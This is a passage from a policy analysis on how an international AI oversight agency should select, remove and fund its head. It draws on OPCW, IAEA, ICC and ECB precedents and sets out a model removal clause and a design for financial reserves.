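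The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that Almir Šahović, the last rival to withdraw, was also the chairperson of the Conference, the body that would fill the post. Nothing suggests that he misused his position, and he lost, but an AI agency could easily bar candidates from chairing the body that chooses its head. It could put this rule in a code of conduct for candidates, which the World Health Organization has had since 2013.

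The Council recommended Dallafior Matter by consensus, according to India's delegation to the OPCW. Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025), which chaired the Council, called the selection process "challenging". *Sabrina Dallafior appointed as next OPCW director-general* (Xinhua, 2025) reports that the Conference appointed her on 27 November without objection.

The Council finished more than nine months before the post fell vacant, but the November session was the Conference's last regular one before Arias's term ended. If the Council had missed that session, the members would have needed a special one to appoint a successor before the vacancy.

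Russia was only an observer in the Council and had no vote there. In November 2025 it failed to win a seat for the third year in a row (Krychkovska, 2025, *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). TASS reported that Russia had asked in November 2018 for written rules on electing the Director-General, including fair rotation among regions. It had a point about rotation, since Dallafior Matter is the third head in a row from the OPCW's Western group, after Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey and Arias of Spain. Even so, Russia let her appointment pass in the Conference, where it lacks the veto it has at the UN.

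### What the veto has done to the UN race

The Security Council has also held ten straw polls without agreeing on a Secretary-General. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the first, in late July, with ten "encourage" votes. ABC News reported that she received eleven in the tenth, while four members, including two permanent ones, voted to discourage her.

Grynspan's ten votes in July were two-thirds of the Security Council's 15, which would have been enough under the OPCW's rule. Governments might have voted differently if the poll had counted, and they care more about the UN post than the OPCW's, so the veto may not explain the whole delay. But it has clearly changed who has a chance. The Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh had only eight supporters in the tenth poll, yet diplomats treated her as Grynspan's main rival because only one permanent member opposed her.

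The UN also chooses its Secretary-General late. The Security Council usually settles on someone between October and December, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, for a term that starts on 1 January. In early December 2026 the American ambassador said the Security Council might need "contingency plans", and some diplomats thought one of the UN's under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker.

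### One long term or two short ones?

The OPCW's renewable term lets members replace a poor Director-General without having to prove anything, but it also gives the Director-General an incentive to please them. A single term of seven or eight years would remove both that opportunity and that incentive.

The OPCW's members have renewed all four Directors-General who came up for renewal, including Bustani. Either all four had done well enough, or the members found renewal easier than a new search, or the heads had taken care not to make enemies. If the last explanation is even partly right, the renewable term has done harm that no record would show, without yet correcting a bad appointment.

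Single terms have precedents in sensitive posts. The Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court serves up to nine years and cannot stand again. Like the head of an inspectorate, the Prosecutor investigates people whose governments may be powerful and angry.

But a long single term has its own problems. Governments that cannot correct a mistake for eight years will probably choose more cautiously and may take longer to agree. An expert's knowledge also goes out of date much faster in AI than in chemistry. And a government that dislikes the head has no renewal to block, so it may try to force a resignation or dismissal instead. The United States did this to Bustani when he had three years of his last term left. Early in an eight-year term, a government would have to wait more than twice as long for the head to leave. A single term therefore protects a head only if the rules on removal can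 withstand the extra pressure.

Members could also keep the renewable term but make renewal automatic unless a large majority voted against it. If the OPCW had required 28 of the Council's 41 members to block renewal, the 17 governments that opposed Bustani in March 2002 would have been too few to deny him a further term. Members could still replace a head whom most of them thought incompetent.

Whether the head of an AI agency should serve a single term or a renewable one depends on who would decide on renewal. If the United States and China could each refuse a second term, as they probably could under the MIRI draft, a single term, perhaps of six years, is clearly better. If a larger council decided by a two-thirds vote, renewal would be less dangerous, and automatic renewal would keep most of its benefits.

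### Rafael Grossi and the next job

Even a head who cannot serve again may want another post from the same governments. Rafael Grossi, whose second term as head of the IAEA runs until December 2027, has campaigned for more than a year to become UN Secretary-General while his agency inspects nuclear sites.

Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General overlapped with his work as head of the IAEA from the start. On 29 October 2025 he presented the agency's annual report in New York and then spoke to reporters about Iran, North Korea and his candidacy, as UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025) records. Argentina nominated him four weeks later. The General Assembly and the Security Council had asked candidates with posts in the UN system to "consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. According to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026),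 Grossi replied that this obliged him only to consider it, that he had done so, and that he had to go on working. Grynspan, then head of the UN's trade and development agency, announced that she would step down.

It was unclear whether the request applied to him. Sam Daws, a former UN official, told PassBlue that the IAEA and the OPCW are only "related organisations" of the UN, though he thought that on balance the request did apply. An AI agency might have the same loose connection to the UN, so it would need its own rule.

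The main worry was Russia's veto, because the IAEA monitors the safety of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022. A former senior UN official told PassBlue that Russia might tell Grossi to "back off" over a new problem at the plant, and that Grossi would have to think about his candidacy. The official called this speculative and said Grossi had been firm with Russia in the past.

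Another critic, the political scientist Jean Krasno, objected that Grossi had said Iran was not complying with its obligations shortly before Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. This objection is weaker, because reporting non-compliance is the IAEA's job. Krasno also chairs a campaign to elect a woman as Secretary-General. Daws, who also wants a woman in the post, described Grossi as neutral and steady.

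Nobody has shown that Grossi changed a finding to win votes, but his candidacy gave inspected states a reason to doubt even correct findings. *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (Vilches Arguello, 2025) reports that Iran publicly opposed him in December 2025 because he had not condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Iran also has reason to doubt any critical report from him because he has been asking its enemies for their support.

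The race was still open on 4 December 2026, but Grossi was doing badly. He won seven "encourage" votes in the tenth poll, no more than in the first, and eight members voted to discourage him. ABC News quoted Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group as saying that most diplomats were now concentrating on Grynspan and Nusseibeh.

Little has formally changed at the IAEA. Grossi was still in charge in November, when he spoke to the press after a Board meeting. He can stay for another year if he loses, but he would be dealing with governments that had just rejected him in a secret ballot. If he wins after all, the Board will have to replace him at very short notice.

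To keep its head from running for another public office while in the post, an AI agency could write into the contract that accepting a nomination ends the appointment. A deputy would take over until the council chose a successor. This rule would deter some ambitious candidates, and it wouldn't stop a head from quietly seeking favor with governments before a nomination. A two-year ban on taking government or AI company posts after leaving, with pay for that period, would help prevent that.

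### Choosing the head of an AI agency

The leading AI powers will expect a large say. Wasil and colleagues found that security agreements often give extra weight to countries with advanced capabilities, as the IAEA does with its reserved seats, while trying to represent every region. There is also a practical reason to give these powers a large say, since a head whom the United States or China had rejected from the start might struggle to get inspectors into their data centres or to collect their contributions.

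If each power can veto every candidate, each will look for someone unlikely to cause it trouble. This can still produce a strong head. In 1953, after a deadlock in which the Soviet Union used its veto, the Security Council settled on Dag Hammarskjöld, whom governments took for a cautious administrator, and he became one of the most assertive Secretaries-General. But an agency should not have to rely on the powers misjudging a candidate to get a strong head.

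Requiring consensus gives every member a veto. Consensus worked at the OPCW in 2025 probably because the Council could have voted if it had failed, so a government with few allies had little to gain by holding out. Aiming for consensus but requiring only a two-thirds majority of all council members is therefore better than requiring consensus. However, this rule could produce a head whom one of the two main powers strongly opposed.

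One way around this is to limit the veto instead of abolishing it. An independent panel could draw up a shortlist of seven, and the United States and China could each strike two names. At least three would remain, and the council would choose among them by a two-thirds majority, dropping the candidate with the fewest votes after each round. Parties to commercial disputes often choose arbitrators in a similar way. Each power could exclude the candidates it most objected to, but neither could reject everyone. The list would have to be longer if more countries could strike names. If five countries could each strike two, it would need eleven names to guarantee that one remained.

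Small countries should be able to vote in secret, because a powerful government cannot easily reward or punish votes it cannot see. When a government strikes a candidate from the list, the strike should be public, so that the government has to justify excluding someone qualified.

Governments would try to fill the panel with friends, and might ignore a shortlist that left out their nominees. If governments nominated the candidates and the panel only tested and ranked them, the panel would have less power, but its list would be harder to dismiss. The panel's members could come from national science academies in different regions and serve only once.

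Strict limits on candidates' past jobs would shrink the field considerably. A ban on recent government service, for example, would have excluded Dallafior Matter, who was Switzerland's ambassador to Finland when the OPCW appointed her, and probably most of her ten rivals, nine of whom also had the title of ambassador. Diplomats are also useful in such a post, because its holder has to keep hostile governments talking. It would be enough to require the new head to resign permanently from national service, so that no foreign ministry controlled their next promotion.

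Recent work for an AI company is a more serious problem, since the agency would inspect only a handful of companies and its head could hardly stand aside from every decision about a former employer. It seems justified to require a gap of two or three years between leaving such a company and taking the post, and the sale of any shares. The gap has a serious drawback, because many of the people who best understand how companies train advanced models work for those companies, and their knowledge would be out of date after three years away.

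How much technical knowledge the head needs depends on what the head has to decide. Lawyers and diplomats have run the IAEA since 1981, with scientists below them. But both draft treaties would let the agency change limits on AI training in an emergency, and under the MIRI draft the Director-General would do so personally. A person with that power has to judge within hours which of several disagreeing experts is right. The panel could test for this by giving candidates technical problems they had not seen (OPCW candidates saw their questions in advance) and by asking them to explain a decision to a council of non-specialists. The agency would still need a chief scientist with more recent experience. Rules on past employment could be looser for the chief scientist, as long as the head made the final decision.

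## On what grounds and by what procedure should the head be removable?

Governments may want to dismiss an agency head for doing the job, for example after inspectors report something embarrassing. But a head may also abuse or neglect the post, and the head of an AI agency might be able to halt the most valuable projects in the United States and China. That person could favour one country's laboratories or take money to ignore a forbidden training run. If a treaty only makes dismissal harder, it protects honest and dishonest heads equally. A better rule requires proof of abuse or neglect, because an honest head is much more likely than a dishonest one to survive a fair inquiry.

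Removal for cause means that the members can dismiss the head only on listed grounds that somebody has to prove. The ILO Tribunal leaned towards this approach in Bustani's case when it asked for a hearing before an independent body, but it did not design a procedure. Two treaties contain such a procedure, and both have faced a serious test.

### Article 46 and Karim Khan

Article 46 of the 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, allows the Prosecutor to be removed for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. The Assembly of States Parties, in which all 125 member states sit, decides by secret ballot. Removal requires an absolute majority of all member states, or 63 votes. A judge is harder to remove, because two-thirds of the other judges must recommend it and two-thirds of all member states must agree. The accused official has a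 right to present evidence and make submissions.

In July 2026 the Assembly used the article to dismiss Karim Khan, a British barrister who had been Prosecutor since 2021. He was the first chief prosecutor to be removed this way, according to PBS's *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*. A female aide had accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied.

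The ICC's internal investigators, the Independent Oversight Mechanism, received a report from a third party in May 2024. They closed the matter because the alleged victim declined to file a complaint and would neither confirm nor deny the report. When the allegations against Khan became public in October, he asked for an investigation. The next month, the president of the Assembly of States Parties said that the internal investigators were competent to handle the case, but that she was seeking an outside investigation. The United Nations' Office of Internal Oversight Services took on the case.

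Most of the dates and votes below come from *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the human rights federation FIDH and five other groups, and from Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the ICC. The final count comes from *ICC votes to dismiss Chief Prosecutor Karim Khan* (Dockery and Sinico, 2026).

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Internal investigators | Received the report, which they later closed |
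| 11 November 2024 | Assembly's president | Announced that she was seeking an outside investigation |
| 18 May 2025 | Khan | Took leave, and his two deputies took over |
| 5 December 2025 | Assembly | Changed the rules on removal, by consensus |
| 11 December 2025 | UN investigators | Delivered their report |
| 9 March 2026 | Three outside judges | Delivered a legal opinion |
| 1 April 2026 | Bureau, the Assembly's 21-member executive | Voted 15 to 4, with 2 abstentions, to continue |
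| 8 June 2026 | Bureau | Suspended Khan and referred the case to the Assembly |
| 24 July 2026 | Assembly | Voted 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions, to remove him |

Laucci treats the April vote as the referral to the Assembly, but UN News' *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed* (2026) dates the referral to 8 June.

### Who weighed the evidence?

The investigators' report and the judges' opinion are still confidential, so this account relies on FIDH's summary of leaks to newspapers. The UN investigators reportedly found evidence that Khan had non-consensual sexual contact with the aide and retaliated against two employees who reported her account. The three judges advised that the material did not prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt. They also wrote that many factual disputes were unresolved and that they could not say whether the misconduct had happened.

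The procedure made such a result likely. The UN investigators interviewed witnesses but made no legal findings. The Bureau told the judges to assess the investigators' findings without establishing any facts themselves, so the judges worked from a closed written record. Governments then made the decision, and in June those outside the Bureau had received only a summary of the investigators' report. As far as published accounts show, nobody who judged the case had questioned a witness.

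The investigators and the judges also used different standards of proof. According to Laucci, UN investigators look for reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred, and UN tribunals then require "clear and convincing evidence", meaning that the misconduct is highly probable. The ILO Tribunal, which hears cases from ICC staff, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Karnavas, in *The ICC at an Inflection Point*, called this a high, criminal standard, while Kevin Jon Heller, an adviser to Khan, argued that the ICC had to apply it. FIDH doubted that judges who were not finding facts needed a standard of proof. The members could have prevented this argument by writing a standard into the rules.

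Lawyers disagree about whether the Bureau could continue after the judges' opinion. Laucci argues that it could overrule a finding of misconduct but not a finding of no misconduct. FIDH reads the rules as allowing it to overrule either. The Assembly's rules seem to support FIDH's reading, since they cover an opinion that the facts "establish no misconduct or breach of duty" and, according to FIDH, let the Bureau disagree. Laucci answers that the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence, which rank above the Assembly's rules, give the Bureau no such power.

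The members had written these provisions during the investigation. Jimenez Martinez (2026), in *Strengthening Internal Accountability at the International Criminal Court*, thought the new rules were fairer because they gave an accused official the right to see the investigation report and its evidence. But he objected to the timing, and two months after the change he still could not tell which version applied to Khan. The new rules also gave the Assembly no way to clear Khan, because the Bureau would have had to impose a lesser penalty even if the Assembly had voted against removal.

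The 82 votes to remove Khan were well above the 63 needed, but two short of the two-thirds of all members required to remove a judge. Some of the 30 governments that abstained or did not vote might have acted differently under that stricter rule. Still, it could easily have kept Khan in office even though more than six times as many governments voted to remove him as to keep him.

### The sanctions, and where the case stands

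On 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after the first report about him, Khan applied for arrest warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, his defence minister and leaders of Hamas. In 2025 the United States, which is not a member of the ICC, imposed sanctions on Khan and eight other ICC personnel over investigations concerning Israel and the United States. On 13 July 2026, eleven days before the vote on Khan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that his government would dismantle the court, "if necessary, brick by brick".

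Khan's defenders attributed the accusations to a smear campaign backed by Israeli intelligence, according to ABA Journal's *Top prosecutor for International Criminal Court ousted following sexual misconduct investigation*. FIDH knew of no public evidence that the staff who reported him were part of a plot. It also said that private intelligence firms in London had spent months collecting personal information about the complainant and her family, apparently looking for links to Israel, and had reportedly found none.

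The sanctions probably do not explain the dismissal. The first report of Khan's alleged misconduct came before he applied for the warrants and before the United States imposed sanctions on him, and the United States had no vote. In 2002 it was reportedly ready to pay its contribution to the OPCW if Bustani left. In 2026 it made the ICC's members no public offer in return for Khan's removal. A State Department spokesman welcomed the removal but called Khan "only one small cog" and said that American policy would not change, according to The Citizen's *Criminal prosecutor Khan dismissed by ICC over sexual misconduct allegation* (2026). Some governments may still have voted with Washington in mind, but this cannot be checked because the ballot was secret.

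American policy did affect the hearing. The Assembly met in New York, reportedly because every member has a mission to the UN there. Khan could not attend because the United States, which is hostile to the court and not a member, had barred him from entering. In September the Bureau moved the Assembly's next regular session from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and visa restrictions (ICC, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held in The Hague*, 2026). It could have moved the vote on Khan as well.

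Khan's lawyer has said he will challenge the dismissal, but it is unclear where. Article 46 provides no appeal. The ILO Tribunal has heard ICC judges' complaints about their terms of appointment, but it has never decided whether it can review a removal under Article 46. Khan's two deputies are running the office. According to the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*, applications for the post close on 31 January 2027 and the election is due in December 2027. By then the deputies will have been in charge for more than two and a half years.

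The dismissal came almost 27 months after the first report. For the first year, Khan remained in charge of an office that included people who had reported him.

### Ilmārs Rimšēvičs and the European Central Bank

The governors of the euro area's national central banks sit on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates. Article 14.2 of the ECB's statute protects them from their own governments. A country may remove its governor only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Either the governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge the decision at the European Union's Court of Justice within two months.

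In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him two days later but barred him from acting as governor. He and the ECB both challenged the ban in court. In July, the court's president ordered Latvia to at least let him name a substitute to sit on the ECB's Governing Council. On 26 February 2019, the full ruling, *Rimšēvičs and ECB v Latvia*, annulled the ban.

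Latvia had argued that Article 14.2 did not apply because it had only suspended Rimšēvičs. The judges disagreed, reasoning that an open-ended suspension can be an especially effective form of pressure because the authorities can lift it at any time if they like how the official behaves. Without deciding whether he was guilty, they found that Latvia had not produced sufficient indications of serious misconduct.

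Rimšēvičs could return to work for the last ten months of his term because Latvia, unlike the OPCW, had not yet appointed a successor. The ECB's right to sue was also valuable, because the bank could have defended the office even if the governor had given up. But the ruling still took a year, and Latvia had no fully functioning governor in the meantime.

In 2023, four years after the ruling, a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to prison, and he appealed. The judges in 2019 were still right to insist on evidence, since a government that can suspend an official without it can get rid of anybody. But an AI agency cannot risk reinstating a corrupt head merely because the accusers were slow or secretive, so its procedure has to bring the evidence out early.

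### A model clause

A clause for an AI agency could read:

1. The members may dismiss the Director-General only for serious misconduct, for serious and repeated failure to do the job after a written warning from the Council, or for lasting incapacity. Serious misconduct includes taking instructions from a government or company, and deliberately hiding or altering an inspection finding. A loss of confidence is not a ground, and neither is disagreement with a decision made in good faith.
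2. Any member state, or the agency's inspector general, may bring a charge. It must describe specific acts and the evidence for them.
3. A panel of five people, drawn by lot from a standing list, questions witnesses, hears the Director-General and reports within 90 days, or 150 in a difficult case. It may uphold a charge only on clear and convincing evidence that the Director-General has had a chance to answer.
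4. The panel, or a majority of all the Council's members, may suspend the Director-General on full pay. A suspension by the Council ends after seven days unless the panel confirms it, and no suspension may last more than 180 days. A deputy whom the members appointed in advance takes over with full powers.
5. If the panel upholds a charge, all member states vote by secret ballot within 14 days. For misconduct or incapacity, dismissal needs more yes votes than no votes. For failure to do the job, it needs a majority of all members.
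6. The Director-General or any member state may challenge a dismissal within 14 days. Three judges named in advance rule within another 60 days and can reinstate the Director-General. The agency appoints no successor before then.

The whole process would take about six months, or eight in a difficult case.

A single member can start an inquiry under this clause because a higher threshold would help a powerful state shield a head who was doing it favours. The panel can quickly dismiss a charge that has no evidence. The inspector general can also start an inquiry because the agency's own staff will usually notice misconduct first. An inspector general should not have to wait for a victim's complaint. The ICC's investigators did wait for one, although Laucci argues that their mandate allowed them to proceed without it.

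Laucci proposes that the ICC's members should vote only after an independent panel has found misconduct. The clause adopts this but sets a lower standard of proof than he proposes. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would protect an innocent head better, but it would also leave in charge someone who had very probably sold inspection results. If the agency used the ILO Tribunal for its staff, the treaty would need to state the lower standard expressly, because the Tribunal would otherwise probably apply its own.

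Governments may base a charge on intelligence they do not want to share. The panel could let a lawyer with security clearance examine such material on the head's behalf, but it would have to ignore anything that nobody on the head's side could see. This rule will occasionally keep a guilty head in office, but without it any country with a large intelligence service could have a head dismissed on its word.

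The voting rule looks lenient because the panel provides most of the protection. In 2002 the vote was the only safeguard, so the counting rule mattered a great deal. Once five independent people have found that a head hid inspection results, there is less reason to count absent governments against removal. Poor performance is more a matter of opinion and easier for hostile governments to exaggerate, so the clause requires a majority of all members to remove a head on that ground. Governments should be able to vote remotely, which would also have removed the ICC's reason for meeting in New York.

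The clause needs one change for an agency whose Council consists only of the United States and China, as in one of the draft treaties. Because there would be no wider membership to vote, a panel finding against the head could end the appointment automatically unless both countries agreed to keep the head. Neither country alone could then protect a head it favoured, and the two together could not dismiss a head whom the panel had cleared.

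### The charges of 2002 under the clause

Under these rules, the charge of "lack of confidence" in Bustani would have failed at once, because it is not a ground for removal. The complaint about Iraq would also have failed unless the panel found that he had acted in bad faith, since the member states had told him to seek universal membership. The 17 votes against him in the Executive Council would not have been enough to suspend him, because suspension would have required a majority of its 41 members, which is 21.

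The overspending in 2000 would have deserved an inquiry. But only individual governments had complained, and the Council had not formally warned Bustani. Even if the panel had upheld the charge, the 48 votes for removal were far short of a majority of the OPCW's 145 members.

Two other accusations were more dangerous for Bustani, that he had threatened punitive inspections and that he had offered his deputy's post to an American. Either could amount to serious misconduct, and if the panel had upheld one, the vote of 48 to 7 would have been enough to dismiss him. The clause therefore might not have kept him in office. But a panel could have asked the Americans where the document containing the offer came from and questioned the people around Bustani, which nobody did in 2002.

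### A head who hides a finding

Suppose inspectors at a data centre in a powerful country discover that a company has trained a model far above the legal limit. A minister hints that the country will support the Director-General for another post, and the Director-General deletes the finding from the report. An inspector takes the original to the inspector general, who brings a charge.

The country's allies might block a suspension in the Council, but the panel could order one itself. The deputy would take over and send the missing finding to the members, so the agency could deal with the violation before the verdict.

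The Director-General would probably say that the inspectors' measurements were unreliable and that an unfounded accusation could have wrecked the treaty. That might be true, and a head has to be free to hold back a doubtful finding. The panel would look for signs of an honest decision, such as a written explanation or an order to send the inspectors back. The agency should therefore require its head to record the reasons whenever a report leaves out a finding. An honest head could use that record to prove good faith fairly easily, while a dishonest one would have to invent reasons when the inspectors could still contradict them.

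If the panel upheld the charge, the powerful country might press others to abstain. Suppose that in an agency with 150 members, 60 voted for dismissal, 25 voted against and 65 abstained. The Director-General would lose the post if only votes for and against counted, but would keep it if dismissal for misconduct required a majority of all members, or 76 votes.

### What if there is no time for a hearing?

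A crisis over advanced AI could develop in days, and a Director-General who was reckless, compromised or unable to cope could do great harm before any panel reported. This is a good reason to allow quick suspension, but not to dismiss someone without a hearing. Mahley also cited urgency when he rejected an inquiry in 2002.

Under the clause, the Council could suspend the head on the day it met, and the panel would have a week to look at the evidence. If the treaty gave it the power, the Council could often reverse a wrong decision to tighten or relax a limit on training instead of acting against the head. For the most dangerous decisions, such as permitting a training run above the limit, the treaty could also require the deputy's signature.

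Fast suspension can also be abused. A government whose company was about to start a forbidden training run might collect enough votes to suspend the head for the week when the run was due to start. To remove the incentive, a suspension should leave all inspections and orders in force, and the acting head should have the same emergency powers as the suspended one.

If a powerful government can choose the deputy, it gains a friendly acting head whenever it can arrange a suspension. The members should therefore choose the deputy by the same procedure as the head, but from a different country, and the head should have no power to replace the deputy. The members should also name a third person to take over if the deputy is involved in the same misconduct as the head.

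## How can the head be protected from pressure through money and governments?

Bustani had a fixed term, and the treaty forbade governments to influence him. Neither protected him when the United States reportedly threatened to withhold its dues, and a better removal procedure would not have protected him either. A government that cannot dismiss a head can leave the agency short of money until the head gives in. It can also put pressure on the head through the head's home government, senior staff, or the information and equipment that inspectors depend on.

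### Who pays, and who has not paid

At the OPCW, the United States owes 22 per cent of the contributions for 2026, or €17.6 million, and China owes 20.2 per cent, or €16.2 million, according to the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025). Japan, an American ally, was the second-largest payer in 2002 but is now third, with 7 per cent, behind China, an American rival. The IAEA charges its largest contributor a basic rate of 25 per cent (IAEA, *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget*, 2025).

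| Organisation | US share | US and China together | Unpaid money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | 22% | 42% | A quarter of the €83 million budget missing in late November |
| IAEA | 25% | 45% | In June, cash to last only until mid-August |
| UN regular budget | 22% | 42% | US more than $2 billion behind in August |
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | 22% | 42% | US $156 million and €102 million behind at the end of August |

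On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior Matter told the OPCW's members that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that she had written to staff that operational work would pause in December, and that the largest payer had not paid its full contribution. The shortage may interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (Prime, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that in October the United States had paid about 20 per cent of its dues for the year. If it paid nothing more before the announcement, it owed about €14 million, roughly two-thirds of the shortfall.

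American payments sometimes arrive late only because the American financial year starts in October and the OPCW's in January, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* explains. But this difference cannot explain debts as old as those at the FAO. The FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that by the end of August the United States had paid nothing for 2026 and still owed $90 million and €58 million from earlier years. Britain had also paid nothing for 2026, but it had no older debts.

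At the UN, the United States has openly used its money to bargain. Amiri and Lee (2026), in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, reported that the Trump administration had demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support. The planned payment included $725 million for the regular budget, close to one year of American dues.

China is part of the problem too. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, wrote that both countries increasingly pay the IAEA late, and called the delays "bullying behaviour". But smaller members were also late. In June more than half of the IAEA's members had not paid for the year, according to the European Union's statement in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

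The United States has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization (WHO), and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention. It remains a member of the OPCW and the IAEA, where the damage has come from unpaid dues. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department had described two leading nonproliferation agencies as directly advancing American national security, yet both faced limits on their funding. An AI agency therefore cannot assume that a government will pay for inspections just because it benefits from them.

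The United States owes money to so many organisations that its debts are probably not aimed at Dallafior Matter. But they show how quickly one member can halt an inspectorate's work, and a government that did want a head to leave could withhold money for that purpose.

### How large a reserve would be enough?

An agency with a reserve can wait out a member's threat to withhold its contributions. The reserve should equal the member's share of total contributions multiplied by the number of years the agency has to survive without it. If the member pays 22 per cent, two years would require a reserve of 44 per cent of one year's total contributions.

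Replacing the American contribution to the OPCW would take €17.6 million for 2026 and, on the contributions planned for 2027, €17.8 million, or €35.4 million for both years. If the Secretariat could save 5 per cent of total contributions each year without cancelling inspections, about €27 million would be enough. This reserve would have to be additional to the Working Capital Fund, which covers gaps in cash and has a target of €8 million to €9 million, according to the budget decision of the OPCW (2025). Even when full, that fund would replace the American contribution for only about six months, and it also has to cover other members' late payments.

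A 5 per cent surcharge on everyone's dues would take almost nine years to fill a reserve of €35.4 million. The members could instead let the Secretariat keep money that arrives too late to spend, which normally goes back to them. For 2023 this surplus was €3.4 million, and the Conference made an exception by putting it into special funds and later budgets. A surplus of that size every year would fill the reserve in about ten years without raising anyone's dues.

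The UN has begun to change a similar practice. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly barred members from demanding the return of unspent funds until they have paid their contributions, The Manila Times (2026) reported. Two days later UN officials still feared that the organisation would run out of cash by the end of August (Louis, *UN risks going broke by August end*, 2026). Better accounting helps with ordinary payment delays, but it can't make up for the loss of a fifth of the income.

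The OPCW rebuilt its own reserve fund between 2016 and 2024 and improved its finances, according to the *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). It still had to order a pause in 2026, when the American debt alone was probably larger than the fund. A reserve may also encourage members to pay late, and in 2025 the Conference urged the Secretariat and the members to rely less on the fund.

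An AI agency could avoid the slow build-up by requiring each member to deposit two years' dues when it joins, since governments are probably most willing to pay just after agreeing a treaty. A member paying a quarter of a budget as large as the IAEA's would deposit about €220 million, a small fraction of the cost of a large AI data centre. If the United States and China split the budget equally, as they might under the MIRI draft, each would deposit a full year's budget.

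The reserve should pay out automatically once a large contribution is 90 days late, and only up to the missing amount. The member withholding the money could lobby against withdrawals if the Council had to approve each one. If the head could draw on the reserve freely, withdrawals could hide overspending like the OPCW's in 2000.

### Caps and voting rights

Capping each member's share of the budget reduces both the threat from a member withholding money and the reserve needed to meet it. If no OPCW member paid more than 10 per cent, a reserve to cover two years without the largest contributor would fall to about €16 million. But the other members would have to pay 38 per cent more. Japan's bill would rise from €5.6 million to about €7.8 million, and it might reasonably object to subsidising two richer economies.

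The UN's experience complicates the case for using caps on contributions to protect against pressure. In 2000 the UN lowered the maximum share of its regular budget that any one member pays from 25 to 22 per cent. It did so under financial pressure from the United States, which demanded the change and had made payment of its old debts conditional on such reforms.

Loss of voting rights has worked better against long defaults than against delays. The IAEA suspends a member's vote when the member is more than two years behind on its dues. Carlson and Tilemann found that this had so far deterred prolonged default, though a member can still cause a crisis by paying much less than two years late. At the OPCW in 2002, thirty states lost their votes under a similar rule, although many of them owed very little, while the United States kept its vote.

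A large member may not mind losing its vote enough to pay what it owes. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after the agency admitted Palestine, lost its vote in 2013, and did not pay to regain it. UNESCO had to cut programmes and posts, but it survived the loss of 22 per cent of its contributions, and its Director-General, Irina Bokova, won a second term in 2013. The dispute was about Palestine's admission, not about her, so other governments had no reason to think that replacing her would bring the money back.

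An AI agency could suspend a large contributor's vote on appointing or removing the head once its dues are 90 days late, and keep the usual two-year rule for small contributors. In 2002 this would have removed the United States' vote, one out of 48, and would not have changed the result. On a council of two, where each vote is a veto, the penalty would be severe, so the two powers would probably never accept it.

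### Income from elsewhere

The OPCW expected €79,800 from interest and other income in 2026, about 0.1 per cent of its budget. To replace the American contribution with investment income, it would need about €590 million invested at a return of 3 per cent. That is more than seven times the contributions it receives each year, and no government is likely to provide it.

Fees are a more realistic source of income. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mostly for international patent and trademark applications, so it depends little on its members' dues. An AI agency could charge companies for registering large clusters of chips or for reviewing training runs. The treaty should fix the fees and make companies pay before they may start, because states were slow to reimburse the OPCW for its early inspections. But a few companies would pay most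 of the fees, and their governments could tell them to stop paying.

The WHO's members replaced some of the lost American money. In May 2025 they approved a 20 per cent rise in membership fees, their second in a row (Health Policy Watch), which adds $90 million a year, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* (Health Policy Watch) reported that China had opposed the increase beforehand. If the United States left the OPCW, the remaining members would have to pay 28 per cent more to keep the budget the same. If it stayed but refused to pay, the other members' shares would not rise automatically, so an agency can be worse off when a member stops paying than when it withdraws.

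Voluntary donations are a poor substitute for dues because donors can choose what to support. The OPCW's members decided that voluntary money should pay for most of the work in Syria. In October 2026, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An AI agency should pay for inspections from dues and accept donations only for work it could do without. Donations from people who made their fortunes in AI would create a conflict of interest.

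### Approaches to the head's own government

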